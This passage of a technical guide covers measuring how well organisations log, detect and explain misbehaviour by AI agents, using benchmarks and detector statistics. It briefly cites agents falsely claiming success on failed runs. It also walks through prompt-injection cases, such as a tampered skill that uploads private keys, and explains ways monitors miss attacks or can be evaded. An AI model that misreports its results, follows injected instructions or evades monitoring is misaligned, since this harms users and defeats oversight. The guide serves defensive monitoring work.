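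Each share must be a percentage of calls, as in the table. If the company logs 90% of its known agents, but the other 10% make half the calls, the second share is 50%, and monitoring coverage falls to 32%.

The breakdown also shows where an improvement would help most. Completing every record would raise monitoring coverage from 58% to 73%, while finding every unknown agent would raise it only to 62%. But the share of calls from known agents is the hardest to estimate, and 95% may be far too high. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's finding that its customers' security teams saw roughly a third of the AI in use. If known agents made the same share of calls, monitoring coverage would be 21%.

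An organisation can estimate each share separately:

- For known agents, it can compare its inventory with the results of scans and with the accounts that call its internal services.
- For agents with logging, it should count those whose records have actually arrived in the past day. (Elastic's deployment showed green while some machines sent nothing.)
- For captured calls, it needs a second log or a set of test calls.
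- For complete records, it can inspect a random sample. If 160 of 200 records are complete, the share is 80%, give or take about 5.5 percentage points.
- For examined records, it can compare the number of records a detector processed with the number in storage.

A detector can examine a session without recognising that it is malicious. The detector at Uber screens every session, but it missed 14 of 42 malicious tasks on a benchmark that Li and colleagues built to test it. Those 14 would still count towards monitoring coverage, so the organisation has to measure the detector's success rate separately.

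### What a usable record contains

The fourth share depends on what the organisation counts as a complete record. Seven fields cover most of what an investigator needs. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the data that software emits about its own operation, has conventions for recording AI activity as spans. A span is the record of one operation, such as a tool call. The right-hand column compares the seven fields with the tool-call span in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

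| Field | What it lets an investigator do | In the tool-call span |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Find other agents with the same fault | No field of its own |
| Person or system on whose authority the agent acts | Decide whether the call was permitted | No field of its own |
| Triggering instruction | Tell a user's request from an attacker's text | Optional, in the separate span for the model request |
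| Tool and arguments | See exactly what the agent asked for | Name recommended, arguments optional |
| Result | See whether the call succeeded and what data came back | Optional, apart from the type of any error |
| Time | Put events in order and compute durations | Start and end of every span |
| Link to the parent call | Trace a chain of calls back to its origin | Identifier of the parent span |

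OpenTelemetry leaves the optional fields off by default because arguments and results may hold sensitive information, and recording the content of conversations can be expensive and raise legal problems. An organisation that installs the standard logging and keeps the default settings will learn that an agent called a shell tool at 14:02 but not which command it ran. By the definition above, none of its records would be complete, so its logging coverage would be zero.

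Even with every logging option on, the organisation must add some fields itself. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent's own operations, so the organisation can record the agent's identity with those operations and link the tool calls to that record. The person's identity usually has to come from the company's login system. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add logging by hand for any tool calls that the automatic logging doesn't cover, such as calls to home-made tools, so a tool they forget can be missing from an otherwise complete log.

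These conventions are still under development and, according to *Moved*, a notice on OpenTelemetry's website, now have their own repository. An organisation should therefore note which version it uses when it reports the share of complete records.

Older security standards have almost the opposite gaps. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, requires an audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identity of who or what was involved. The requirement covers identity, which the tool-call span lacks, but not the triggering instruction or the parent call. A log can therefore meet it without showing whether an agent sent a file because its user asked or because it followed an instruction on a web page.

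Engineers who monitor performance often keep only a sample of their spans, since a tenth of the data is enough to show that a service is slow. If a security team takes its records from a store that keeps a tenth of spans, its logging coverage can't exceed about 10%, however complete each record is.

### Where to record the calls

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how much the location of the log matters. An attacker adds a line to a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The line tells the agent to refresh a cache by running a script. The script uploads the user's private keys for remote machines to an outside server, then does the work the user expects.

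An organisation can record calls in the agent framework (the software that runs the agent's loop), a gateway (a server between agents and their tools), the operating system, or the service that receives the request.

| Place | What it records in the example | What it generally misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | One shell command that finished successfully | What a script does once it is running |
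| Tool gateway | Nothing, because the shell is on the user's own machine | Local tools, and often the user's request and the agent's reasoning |
| Operating system | A program opening a private key and connecting to an unknown host | The reason for the action, and activity in virtual machines or the cloud |
| Receiving service | Nothing the company can see, because the server is the attacker's | Everything the agent does elsewhere |

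A framework log can show a script as a single action even when the script does many things. In another run that Bühler and colleagues examined, the agent wrote a short script to check the titles of seven publications. The agent's log shows one action, but the operating system recorded 35 connections to a publication database.

A gateway collects calls from many machines and frameworks in one place, with arguments and results, but Li and colleagues decided against relying on one at Uber. They argue that gateways require changes to the agent software, don't work with streamed responses, and omit the context a detector needs to judge whether an action fits the user's request. These objections matter less for an agent that uses only a few business applications and has no shell.

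The receiving service is the only one of the four that routinely records calls from agents nobody knows about. A customer database, for example, logs every query, whoever sends it. But it may record only the name of the employee whose account the agent used. A design from the password company 1Password, summarised in tl;dr sec's *Figma's Agentic Detection, Agent Identity, Uber's Agent-(E)DR*, addresses this by giving the agent access tokens that name both the human and the agent. If the service logs both names, its logs show which of the two made the request.

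With a commercial assistant, the customer may have only the log that the vendor provides. In August 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman described a gap in the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's documents. The log normally listed the files Copilot used in an answer, but it omitted a file if the user asked Copilot to summarize it without linking to it. Microsoft fixed the fault that month but did not notify customers, so a company that relied on the older logs had no reason to think they were incomplete. It could have found the gap by requesting a few such summaries and checking whether the log listed each file.

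For an agent with a shell, it is probably best to combine a framework log, which records the instruction and arguments, with an operating-system log, which records what the command did. The two logs need a common identifier, such as the command's process number, or an investigator will have to match entries by time. One tool call can produce thousands of operating-system events, so a measure of logging coverage should include each call once. The call's record should count as complete only if someone could find out what the command did.

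### What AgentSpy and Uber's system record

AgentSpy runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the requests that the agent and all its subprocesses make to the operating system. The log shows which programs they start, which files they open and which hosts they contact. To limit the log's size, AgentSpy drops very frequent events that don't name a file, host or program, such as repeated reads from an open file. An investigator can therefore see that the agent opened a file but not how much of it the agent read.

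Bühler and colleagues tested AgentSpy on five kinds of tampered skill, with five runs each. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs, and AgentSpy's rules detected 14 of those. In all four missed attacks, a script added a malicious address to the settings of a code project. The rules allow changes inside the agent's working folder, so they did not flag this one. AgentSpy raised no false alarms in the 32 runs without malicious behaviour.

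Running times with and without monitoring did not differ significantly in 12 pairs of tests. With only ten runs per condition and widely varying running times, the tests could have detected only a large slowdown. The result suggests that speed is not a serious obstacle to this kind of logging, but it does not prove that the logging causes no slowdown. Running every agent in a separate virtual machine is also a bigger change than most companies would make just to get better logs.

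Uber's system, ADR, is easier to install on ordinary laptops. Coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code already save their session histories on the user's machine, and a small program called the ADR Sensor reads these files every hour. It collects the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls with their arguments and results, and a list of installed packages and tool servers. Each run takes about 0.18 seconds.

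Unlike AgentSpy, the Sensor captures the reasons behind an action, but it misses anything the agent's own history leaves out. If an agent runs a script, for example, the history may contain only the command, not what the script did. The Sensor also has to parse each product's file format, so it would have nothing to read from a home-made agent without such files.

Examining the records costs more than collecting them. In the benchmark, ADR's detector cost an average of $0.024 per task. A cheap model classified 41% of the tasks as harmless, and a more expensive one analyzed the rest. If a real session costs the same, 10,000 sessions a day would cost $240, or about $88,000 a year. Real sessions may be much shorter or longer than the benchmark's tasks, which average 28.5 tool calls.

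### Estimating missing calls from two logs

If two logs record the same kind of call independently, their overlap gives an estimate of how many calls both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose a framework log holds 900 calls, an operating-system log holds 800, and 720 calls are in both. The estimated total is 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000 calls. Together the logs hold 980 distinct calls, so both missed about 20.

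The framework log has 720 of the 800 calls in the operating-system log, or 90%. If the operating-system log is a fair sample of all calls, the framework log has about 90% of all calls too. It has 900 calls, so the total is about 1,000. In general, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ ÷ m, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two logs and m is the number of calls in both.

| | In the operating-system log | Not in it | Total |
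|---|---|---|---|
| In the framework log | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Not in it | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Every figure in the table comes from counting except the 20 calls missing from both logs, which are an estimate. With 800 calls to compare, chance alone makes the 90% uncertain by about two percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is larger because missing calls tend to cluster by machine or session.

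The method overestimates coverage when both logs miss the same calls. Suppose some agents make another 500 calls in virtual machines that neither log records. The true total is then 1,500 calls, of which the framework log covers 60%, but the estimate stays at 90% because it uses only logged calls.

A weaker version of the same problem occurs when both logs miss more calls on the same machines. Suppose agents make 500 calls on servers, where both logs capture everything, and 500 on laptops, where the framework log captures 300 calls, the operating-system log captures 250, and 150 calls appear in both. Across all 1,000 calls, the framework log holds 800 and the operating-system log 750, with 650 in both. The formula gives a total of 923 calls and coverage of 87% for the framework log, although its true coverage is 80%. Applying the formula to servers and laptops separately gives 500 + 500 =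 1,000 calls and the correct 80%. An organisation should therefore split the data by machine type, agent and tool whenever it has enough calls in each group.

Comparing two logs is useless for measuring coverage if both contain the same information. If Uber compared its Sensor's records with those of another program that read the same history files, the two would agree almost perfectly, but both would lack every call that the agent didn't write to those files. For calls to a particular service, it is better to compare a framework log with the service's own log. Harmless test calls can reveal gaps that both logs share.

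Poor matching causes the opposite error. If the clocks differ or one log abbreviates the commands, some calls recorded in both logs will look like separate calls. Failing to match 72 of the 720 pairs would raise the estimated total to 1,111 and lower the framework log's apparent coverage to 81%. An analyst should check a sample of unmatched calls by hand before concluding that the log is missing them.

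### Records that someone changed or nobody can read

A record is useful only if it survives until the investigation. A sensor that collects a log every hour gives a compromised agent up to an hour to alter it, so it is safest to send each record immediately to a server the agent cannot access. Numbering the records reveals deletions, and adding to each record a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one reveals later changes.

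A laptop that sends no records may have no agents running, or someone may have removed the sensor. Agent Detector therefore writes a summary after each scan even when it finds nothing, and Canale and Soulis recommend treating a day without a summary as a warning sign. They also warn that any program running under the user's account can forge an event in the detector's name, so the central log should accept scan results only from the system account.

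Other records are authentic but unreadable. Some AI providers return the model's reasoning in encrypted form, according to Bühler and colleagues, so the log contains actions without an explanation. Logging software may cut off long outputs, and an agent may encode a command so that it looks like random characters. An automatic check that a field isn't empty will miss these problems. When reviewers inspect the sample of 200 records, they should try to state what the agent did in each one, and count the record as incomplete if they can't. An organisation should also subtract any records it knows were altered.

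### Privacy and storage

The fields that make a log record useful also make it sensitive, because prompts may contain personal information and results may contain customer data. Agents also handle passwords and keys. Li and colleagues found hundreds of cases in which such secrets had left Uber's network through agent sessions, and a log that copies whole sessions will collect the same secrets in one place. Uber removes secrets from stored records where it can, encrypts the records in transit and lets only security staff read them. Replacing a secret with a keyed fingerprint is better than deleting it, because investigators can then check whether the same secret appears in another session without learning what it is.

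Agent Detector collects much less. It never reads prompts or the contents of files, and it records the presence of a secret key but not its value. An organisation can use this data to find out which agents exist, but it is far too little to reconstruct what they did. It might reasonably run a scanner like this on every laptop and keep full records only for agents that can reach important systems.

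Even a minimal scanner monitors employees. Canale and Soulis note that hourly results build up into a timeline of when each person works with an agent. In their reading of EU data protection law, an employer can usually rely on its legitimate interest in security, but must collect no more than it needs and tell employees about the monitoring. They do not consider consent a sound basis, because employees can rarely refuse freely. In France, companies with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council before introducing such monitoring.

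The size of the log depends mostly on whether it includes results. Elastic's 13 million events in two months would take up 26 gigabytes at 2 kilobytes each, a plausible size for a record with a command and a few identifiers. If full results brought the average to 50 kilobytes, the total would be 650 gigabytes. Over 13 months, which is how long Uber keeps its records, the totals would be about 170 gigabytes and 4.2 terabytes. That much disk space is easy to buy, but security logging products often charge by volume, and searches slow down as the log grows. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content of conversations in separate storage, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the log. The same arrangement works for tool arguments and results.

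Many organisations will want to delete call arguments and results early because they are bulky. If a company deletes them after 30 days and keeps the other fields for 13 months, its older records no longer meet its own definition of a complete record. Its logging coverage might be 65% for last week's calls and zero for calls from three months ago. An organisation that reports a single coverage figure should therefore give the age of the calls included, and if its incidents often take more than 30 days to discover, it should also calculate coverage for calls that old.

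## Measuring time to first alert

Time to first alert is A − F, where F is the time of the first unauthorised action and A is the time of the first alert, both taken from the incident record. Choosing which alert to count is difficult because a large monitoring system produces alerts all day, and some will concern the affected machine around the time of the incident by chance.

### Which alert counts

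Suppose an agent on an employee's laptop starts copying customer files without permission at 11:00. At 11:20 an alert warns that the laptop has an outdated browser, and at 16:00 another reports the copying. Time to first alert is five hours, but a team that counts any alert from the same laptop would report 20 minutes. This can happen without dishonesty, because an investigator who searches old alerts for anything relevant will usually find something.

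A loose rule for matching alerts to incidents can make a useless monitoring system look good. If a laptop sets off an average of two false alerts a day at random times, there is an 86% chance (1 − e⁻²) of at least one in the 24 hours after F. A team that accepts any alert from the same machine within a day would report that it detected 86% of its incidents, with a median time to first alert of just under seven hours for those it detected.

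The organisation should set its rule for matching alerts to incidents before it looks at any incident. A reasonable rule is that the alert must point to at least one unauthorised action in the incident record, or to a direct effect of one, such as a network connection, and must have fired after that action. If a detector flags only whole sessions, its alerts can count if the stated reason fits what the agent did. For example, if the agent copied files without authorisation, an alert about possible data theft would count, but one about excessive cost would not. Someone other than the person who built the detector should apply the rule.

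*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026), a benchmark for monitors of coding agents, gives no credit for alerts that fire before an agent's first rogue step. One monitor tested on it compares each step with 847 text patterns. It flagged 86% of the rogue runs, but its first alert came on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Only 23% of those alerts came at the first rogue step or within the next three, about what a monitor that picked steps at random would achieve. If premature alerts had counted, this monitor would have looked both sensitive and very fast.

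The benchmark records only the first alert in each run, so a correct alert that follows a false one gets no credit. An organisation measuring its own incidents can instead use the later, correct alert, because that is when responders first had accurate information to act on.

Occasionally an alert correctly warns of an unsafe action before it happens. In the purchasing-agent example, a scanner might have flagged the hidden text when the agent opened the help page, 20 seconds before the forbidden lookup. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) measures this as lead time, the number of steps from the first flag to the unsafe action. Lead time is zero if the first flag comes at the unsafe action, and is left empty if there is no flag. It is best to report early warnings separately, because early and late alerts cancel out in an average. The best monitor in *StepShield* had a median delay of zero,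 but its mean delay was −0.4 steps because 7% of its alerts were premature.

### Firing, delivery and acknowledgement

An alert fires when the monitoring system creates it, is delivered when it reaches someone on duty, and is acknowledged when that person confirms having seen it. The incident record uses the firing time as A and should also include the delivery and acknowledgement times.

Suppose an alert fires at 02:10 and goes to a shared mailbox that nobody reads until 08:00. An analyst acknowledges it at 08:25. If the alert had gone to a pager, someone would have received it by 02:11. Time to first alert is the same in both cases, so an organisation that reports only this metric will not see that its night alerts go unread for hours.

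Software can make these times misleading. Some products label an alert with the time of the activity it flags, and using that time as A makes every measured delay close to zero. Some ticketing systems acknowledge alerts automatically, which doesn't show that anyone has read them. A person can also acknowledge an alert without recognising the problem, as happened in the eight days after OpenAI's port-sweep alert. Alert explainability concerns whether an alert gives its reader enough information to avoid such a delay.

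### Where the delay comes from

Suppose a session runs from 10:00 to 10:40 and goes wrong at 10:05. A detector reviews every session within 30 minutes of its end. The delay has five parts, shown here for the slowest review the schedule allows.

| Stage | Ends at | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the call | 10:05:02 | 2 seconds |
| Transport to the central log | 10:06 | 58 seconds |
| Waiting for the batch | 11:05 | 59 minutes |
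| Analysis, after which the alert fires | 11:10 | 5 minutes |
| Delivery to the analyst on duty | 11:12 | 2 minutes |

The alert fires 65 minutes after the action. The rest of the session accounts for 35 of those minutes and the review for 30. Waiting takes up 59 of the 65 minutes. Cutting the detector's analysis from five minutes to one would save four minutes. Faster transport would save nothing, because the record would wait longer in the log.

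If a session lasts L minutes, goes wrong at minute u and is reviewed within w minutes of its end, the alert can come up to L − u + w minutes after the session goes wrong. For a 40-minute session that is equally likely to go wrong at any point, with a review equally likely to finish at any time in the following half-hour, the average delay is 20 + 15 = 35 minutes. This schedule works poorly for long sessions, because an agent that runs for four days produces no finished session to review until the fourth day. Reviewing open sessions every ten minutes would limit the wait to ten minutes.

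Recording and transport can also take much longer than in the table. Many logging tools write a call's record only when the call ends, so a script that runs for three hours may not appear in the log until it finishes. Uber's hourly sensor adds half an hour on average and an hour at worst. To find the slowest stage, an organisation needs to know when the call happened, when the central log received it, when analysis began and when the alert fired.

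### Checks before, during and after

An organisation can check a tool call before the agent makes it, later in the session, or after the session ends. The table compares these checks on a 40-minute session in which the agent takes 163 actions an hour, the rate in the July intrusion. It assumes that records reach a live check in one minute and that the check takes ten seconds.

| When the check runs | Alert fires after | Further calls by then |
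|---|---|---|
| Before each action | No delay | 0 |
| During the session | 70 seconds | 3 |
| After the session | Up to 65 minutes | 95 |

Only a check that runs before an action can prevent it, but the agent has to wait for the result. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a prompt-injection monitor that takes about ten seconds per check. The session in the example has about 109 calls, so checking every one would add about 18 minutes. *AgentWatcher* recommends checking only calls on a list of risky ones, such as shell commands and access to credentials, and letting the agent read files and run tests unchecked. If ten of the 109 calls are on the list, the added time falls below two minutes, but the monitor checks only 9% of calls.

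Blocking also distorts the statistics, because a blocked call still counts as an unauthorised action and triggers an alert immediately. If an organisation blocked everything in 90 incidents and took five hours to flag each of ten others, its median time to first alert is zero, so the two groups need separate figures.

A live check can run alongside the agent without slowing it down. But *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, points out that a serious error can then spread beyond repair before the check finishes.

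A live detector can also react quickly to a late step in an attack after missing the start. Bühler and colleagues point out that in the attacks AgentSpy missed, the altered project settings do harm only when the agent later sends code to the malicious address. If the change to the settings was itself unauthorised and the agent sent code three days later, time to first alert would still be three days, even if AgentSpy flagged the transfer within seconds.

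Checks after the session have the most evidence to work with, but the extra evidence may not improve accuracy much. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored methods for predicting or detecting failed agent runs on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every failed run ranks above every successful one. On coding tasks, the best method averaged 0.818 over four points in a run's progress, and the best score on finished runs was 0.850. On customer-service tasks, the figures were 0.645 and 0.665. These gaps are small, though the runs involved ordinary task failures, not attacks, and the two comparisons did not include exactly the same methods.

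### Why speed needs a detection rate and a false-alert count

A detector can have a short time to first alert because it flags only the obvious incidents. Suppose detector X flags two of ten incidents after one minute each, and detector Y flags nine of ten after 30 minutes each. Counting only the incidents each detector flags, X is 30 times faster. A fairer comparison is the share of all incidents that each detector flags within a given time. Within a minute, that is 20% for X and 0% for Y, but within an hour it is 20% for X and 90% for Y.

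*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured how much text a language model produces between starting to make something up and the first alert. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words) in the cases they caught. However, every detector caught fewer than a third of the cases, and counting the misses raised the delay to between 56 and 66 tokens.

False alerts matter because real incidents are rare. Suppose an organisation runs 200,000 agent sessions a day, of which 20 are bad, and its detector flags 90% of the bad sessions and 0.5% of the harmless ones. The detector then produces 18 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so fewer than 2% of alerts are true. If each alert takes five minutes to read, reading them all takes about 85 hours of work a day, or about 11 full-time analysts.

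If π is the share of sessions that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is:

πd ÷ (πd + (1 − π)f)

With π at 0.01%, as in the example, f would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.009% for half the alerts to be real.

Most published tests make this look much easier. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They then tested their own detector, which ranks an attacked session above a harmless one 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of sessions, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. In the example above, bad sessions are 200 times rarer than that, so the same detector would produce about 2,500 false alerts for every true one. The share of alerts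 that were real also varied from 3.9% to 11.7% when they changed only the proportion of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks.

A false-positive rate also needs a unit, such as calls or sessions. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, 39% of harmless 100-call sessions will set off at least one false alert. A vendor could report the same false-positive rate for this detector and the one in the example.

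### The cumulative-sum detector

For one well-studied method, the trade-off between speed and false alerts has a simple mathematical form. The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running score W. Each new tool call changes the score by an amount ℓ, but the score never falls below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ), with W₀ = 0

Here ℓ, the evidence from one call, is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely a misbehaving agent is to make that call than a normal agent. The detector raises an alert when W reaches a threshold h.

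Suppose 10% of a normal agent's calls touch files outside its project, and 50% of a misbehaving agent's calls do. An outside call is five times more likely from the misbehaving agent, so it adds ln 5 = 1.61 to the score. An inside call is less likely from the misbehaving agent (50% against 90%), so it subtracts 0.59. When a normal agent makes one outside call, the score rises to 1.61, and three inside calls return it to zero. A misbehaving agent's score rises by about 0.5 per call on average. A detector that judged each call alone would have to flag every outside call, including 10% of a normal agent's calls, or flag nothing.

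*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, gives the typical delay as approximately h divided by the average evidence per call once the behaviour has changed. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) includes a proof that the mean number of calls before a false alert is at least eʰ. With evidence of 0.5 per call, the two formulas give these values:

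| Threshold h | Typical delay | Mean run to a false alert, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 9 calls | 100 calls |
| 6.9 | 14 calls | 1,000 calls |
| 9.2 | 18 calls | 10,000 calls |
| 13.8 | 28 calls | 1,000,000 calls |

Each increase of 2.3 in h adds about five calls to the delay and makes the guaranteed run ten times longer. For a large organisation, the extra delay is worthwhile. If each of the 200,000 daily sessions has 100 calls, a threshold of 9.2 allows up to about 2,000 false alerts a day. A threshold of 13.8 lowers that limit to about 20 but delays the alert by nine more calls.

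A more sophisticated detector can't do much better with the same evidence. As Itkin explains, each observation supplies a limited amount of evidence on average, and a detector must accumulate a certain total before alerting if false alerts are to be far apart. For 10,000 calls between false alerts, that total is ln 10,000, or 9.2. An organisation that wants faster alerts without more false ones therefore needs to collect more evidence per call, perhaps by recording arguments and results as well as tool names. Raising the evidence from 0.5 to 1 per call would halve the delay to nine calls.

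The delay formula applies only if the misbehaviour lasts long enough. In the example, no call adds more than 1.61 to the score, so an incident of five calls that starts from zero can't reach 9.2, and the detector would miss it however serious the calls were.

### Where agents break the assumptions

The formulas assume that calls are independent, that the designer knows how likely each kind of call is before and after the change, and that the change is abrupt and lasting. Agents violate all of these assumptions to some extent.

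Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that a language model's interactions form a dependent process, because earlier outputs and tool results shape later ones. Suppose a legitimate task requires six files in a row from outside the project. If calls were independent, the chance that any given six in a row would all be outside calls would be about one in a million. But an agent with that task will make those six calls every time, which will raise the score to 9.66 and set off a false alert. The 2021 survey describes a version of CUSUM that handles dependence by judging each call given the earlier ones, but it requires a model of how an agent's calls normally follow from each other.

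The normal pattern also changes when the organisation changes the model. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, calibrated a CUSUM-based monitor on agents running one small open model and applied it to agents running another, with the same tasks and tools. The monitor scored 0.527 on the scale used in *CatchBench*, barely better than chance, and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model raised the score to 0.885. An organisation should therefore recheck its false-alert rate after every model update, because otherwise its trend in time to first alert may reflect only a badly calibrated detector.

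It is even harder to know in advance what misbehaviour will look like. Itkin found that a learned detector extracted less than a quarter of the evidence available in its data, which makes the delay more than four times the theoretical minimum. Dubey's monitors caught most abrupt changes of goal in four of five sets of runs, but every monitor that looked for surprising steps missed gradual drift. An attacker can also exploit the rule. If the agent in the example makes three inside calls for every outside one, the score rises by 1.61 and then falls by 1.76, so it never builds up.

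CUSUM counts calls, not elapsed time. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) notes that the intervals between agent actions differ by orders of magnitude from one deployment to another. A delay of 18 calls lasts under seven minutes for an agent that makes 163 calls an hour, but 18 hours for an agent that makes one call an hour.

CUSUM can still be useful if the threshold comes from real runs instead of the formula. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) set its threshold using successful runs of an agent that operates a desktop computer. The target was false alarms on at most 10% of successful runs, and the actual rate was 6.6%. The alarm caught 42.3% of failed runs, at a median of 31 steps before the end. Allowing false alarms on up to 20% of successful runs raised the detection rate to 56%. The test covered task failures, not attacks. The 31 steps are also not a time to first alert, because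 they are counted back from the end of the run instead of forward from the first error. The results show that an agent's own report cannot replace an alarm, since the agent claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 failed runs.

### Delays measured on agent runs

*StepShield* comes closest to measuring time to first alert directly. Felicia and colleagues used language models to generate coding-agent runs based on real security incidents, and annotators marked the first rogue step in each. The main test used 108 rogue runs and 108 clean runs of the same tasks. Each monitor received the steps one at a time, before the agent would have carried them out. In the table, an alert is on time if it comes at the first rogue step or within the next three.

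| Monitor | Rogue runs flagged | Rogue runs flagged on time | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 86% | 20% | 78% |
| Policy constraints | 24% | 2% | 25% |
| Text patterns, then a language model | 76% | 30% | 44% |
| Language model alone | 95% | 85% | 6% |

The language model, GPT-4.1-mini, had a median delay of zero steps, even though it was small and is now well out of date. It did best on destructive actions, the hijacking of computing resources and attacks through software packages, where all its alerts were on time. For attempts to gain extra privileges, 72% of its alerts were on time.

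Its false positives would still overwhelm a large organisation. At the exact rate of 5.6%, the 200,000 daily sessions would produce about 11,000 false alerts and 19 true ones. Another model, o4-mini, flagged only 0.9% of clean runs and caught 88% of rogue ones, which would mean about 1,800 false alerts and 18 true ones. Real sessions might set off fewer false alerts, because the clean runs in the test had the same tasks as the rogue ones, which probably made them harder to distinguish from rogue runs than ordinary work would be. The runs were also short, averaging fewer than 13 steps in the full dataset, so a four-step window covers a good part of each.

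Dubey's results include a much narrower detector that is almost as quick and far more precise. It checks whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return. It flagged 218 runs with planted faults, 215 of them within one step of the fault, and raised no false alerts in 1,825 healthy runs. But it caught only 46% of the runs with corrupted context, 44% of the runs in which the agent got stuck in a loop, and none of the runs with other kinds of planted fault. An organisation could run such a check on every call for almost nothing, but would need other detectors for most misconduct.

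Delays measured in steps cover only part of the time to first alert, because they leave out recording, transport and waiting. A monitor with a median delay of zero steps can still be up to a day late if it runs once a night. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) reports delays in seconds. Its method took 5.6 seconds on average to detect agents drifting from their goals, with a false-positive rate below 1%. Fixed thresholds took 12.3 seconds, with a false-positive rate of 4.5%. The difference is 6.7 seconds, but the paper puts the gain over fixed thresholds at 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across all types of anomaly, so its figures need checking before anyone uses them as a benchmark.

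## Measuring whether an alert explains itself

In the purchasing-agent example, the alert fired at 14:30 on Wednesday. Suppose it read, "Unusual access to customer records by account svc-purchasing. Severity: medium." The analyst learns that some database queries were odd, but still has to find out which of the agents sharing that account sent them and whether anyone in the company had asked for the data, and decide whether to stop the agent.

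Alert explainability is how accurately and quickly a responder can answer such questions from the alert. Knowing what to do matters as much as answering the other questions, because staff can trace an alert to its source and still let the activity continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

### Six questions

For an alert about an agent, the definition amounts to six questions. The table compares the alert above with a fuller one for the same incident.

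| Question | Short alert | Fuller alert |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | An account that several agents share | Purchasing agent, with its version and session number |
| On whose authority? | No answer | A buyer, who had asked it to check a delivery date |
| What instruction led to the action? | No answer | Text on a supplier's help page, opened 20 seconds earlier |
| What did it touch? | "Customer records" | Four customer records, sent in four emails to one outside address |
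| Why did the system flag it? | "Unusual access" | This agent has no permission to read customer records |
| What should the responder do next? | No answer | Revoke its credentials and look for other agents that opened the page |

The questions about authority and instructions matter more for agents than for most human intruders. Someone investigating a stolen password mainly needs to know whether the account's owner was using it. The purchasing agent was using its own account but wrongly followed a stranger's instructions.

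Alerts from some existing tools cover part of the list. Those from Bühler and colleagues' AgentSpy name the rule that the agent broke and give the values a reader needs to judge the violation. When a process opens a private key, for example, the alert includes its name, command line and working directory. *PROVEX* (2025) adds explanations to a detector that previously reported only a time range and the programs and files involved. In its example, a web server starts a command shell, which reads a sensitive system file, and the alert shows that the web server had never started a shell before. The reader learns which program did what and why it looked suspicious, but not how to respond.

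### What analysts look for

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 security practitioners at 17 organisations about language models in their work. Many wanted a model to give its reasoning and its sources so that they could check an assessment themselves. They also complained that models lack information about their organisation. One interviewee's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because they are large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night.

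In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in real work. Two of the researchers spent 14 months as analysts in a university's security team and built an AI assistant that investigates alerts and drafts reports. Over about three months, their colleagues used it on 108 alerts. The assistant labelled 40 of them uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those 40 as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same tunnelling service, which makes a computer reachable from outside. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, but none of the assistant's tools provided that information. In 12 of the 108 cases, the analysts had to add the device, the user or the content of the traffic by hand.

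Analysts often need help understanding the evidence. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a field study of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to GPT-4 over ten months. The most common questions, 31% of the total, were about understanding a command. So when an alert quotes a long shell command, some readers won't be able to tell from it what the agent touched.

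Analysts ignored 62% of alerts in a study cited by *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025). That figure doesn't measure how badly alerts are explained, because many alerts deserve to be dismissed. In *99% False Positives* (2022), by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, practitioners attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers, where the detector correctly reports something that has a legitimate cause. A good explanation should make those alerts quicker to dismiss, so the dismissal rate could stay the same or even rise.

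### Completeness

Completeness is the share of the six questions that a reader can answer correctly from the alert. To measure it, an organisation can randomly sample past alerts whose facts it has since established. Reviewers who didn't work on those cases read each alert, without searching the logs, and write down their six answers. Someone then marks the answers against the incident record, or against the investigation's findings if the alert was false.

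Suppose the sample has 50 alerts, which makes 300 questions.

| Question | Correct answers (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Which agent | 48 |
| Authority | 30 |
| Instruction | 10 |
| What it touched | 42 |
| Why flagged | 45 |
| What to do next | 20 |
| Total | 195 of 300 (65%) |

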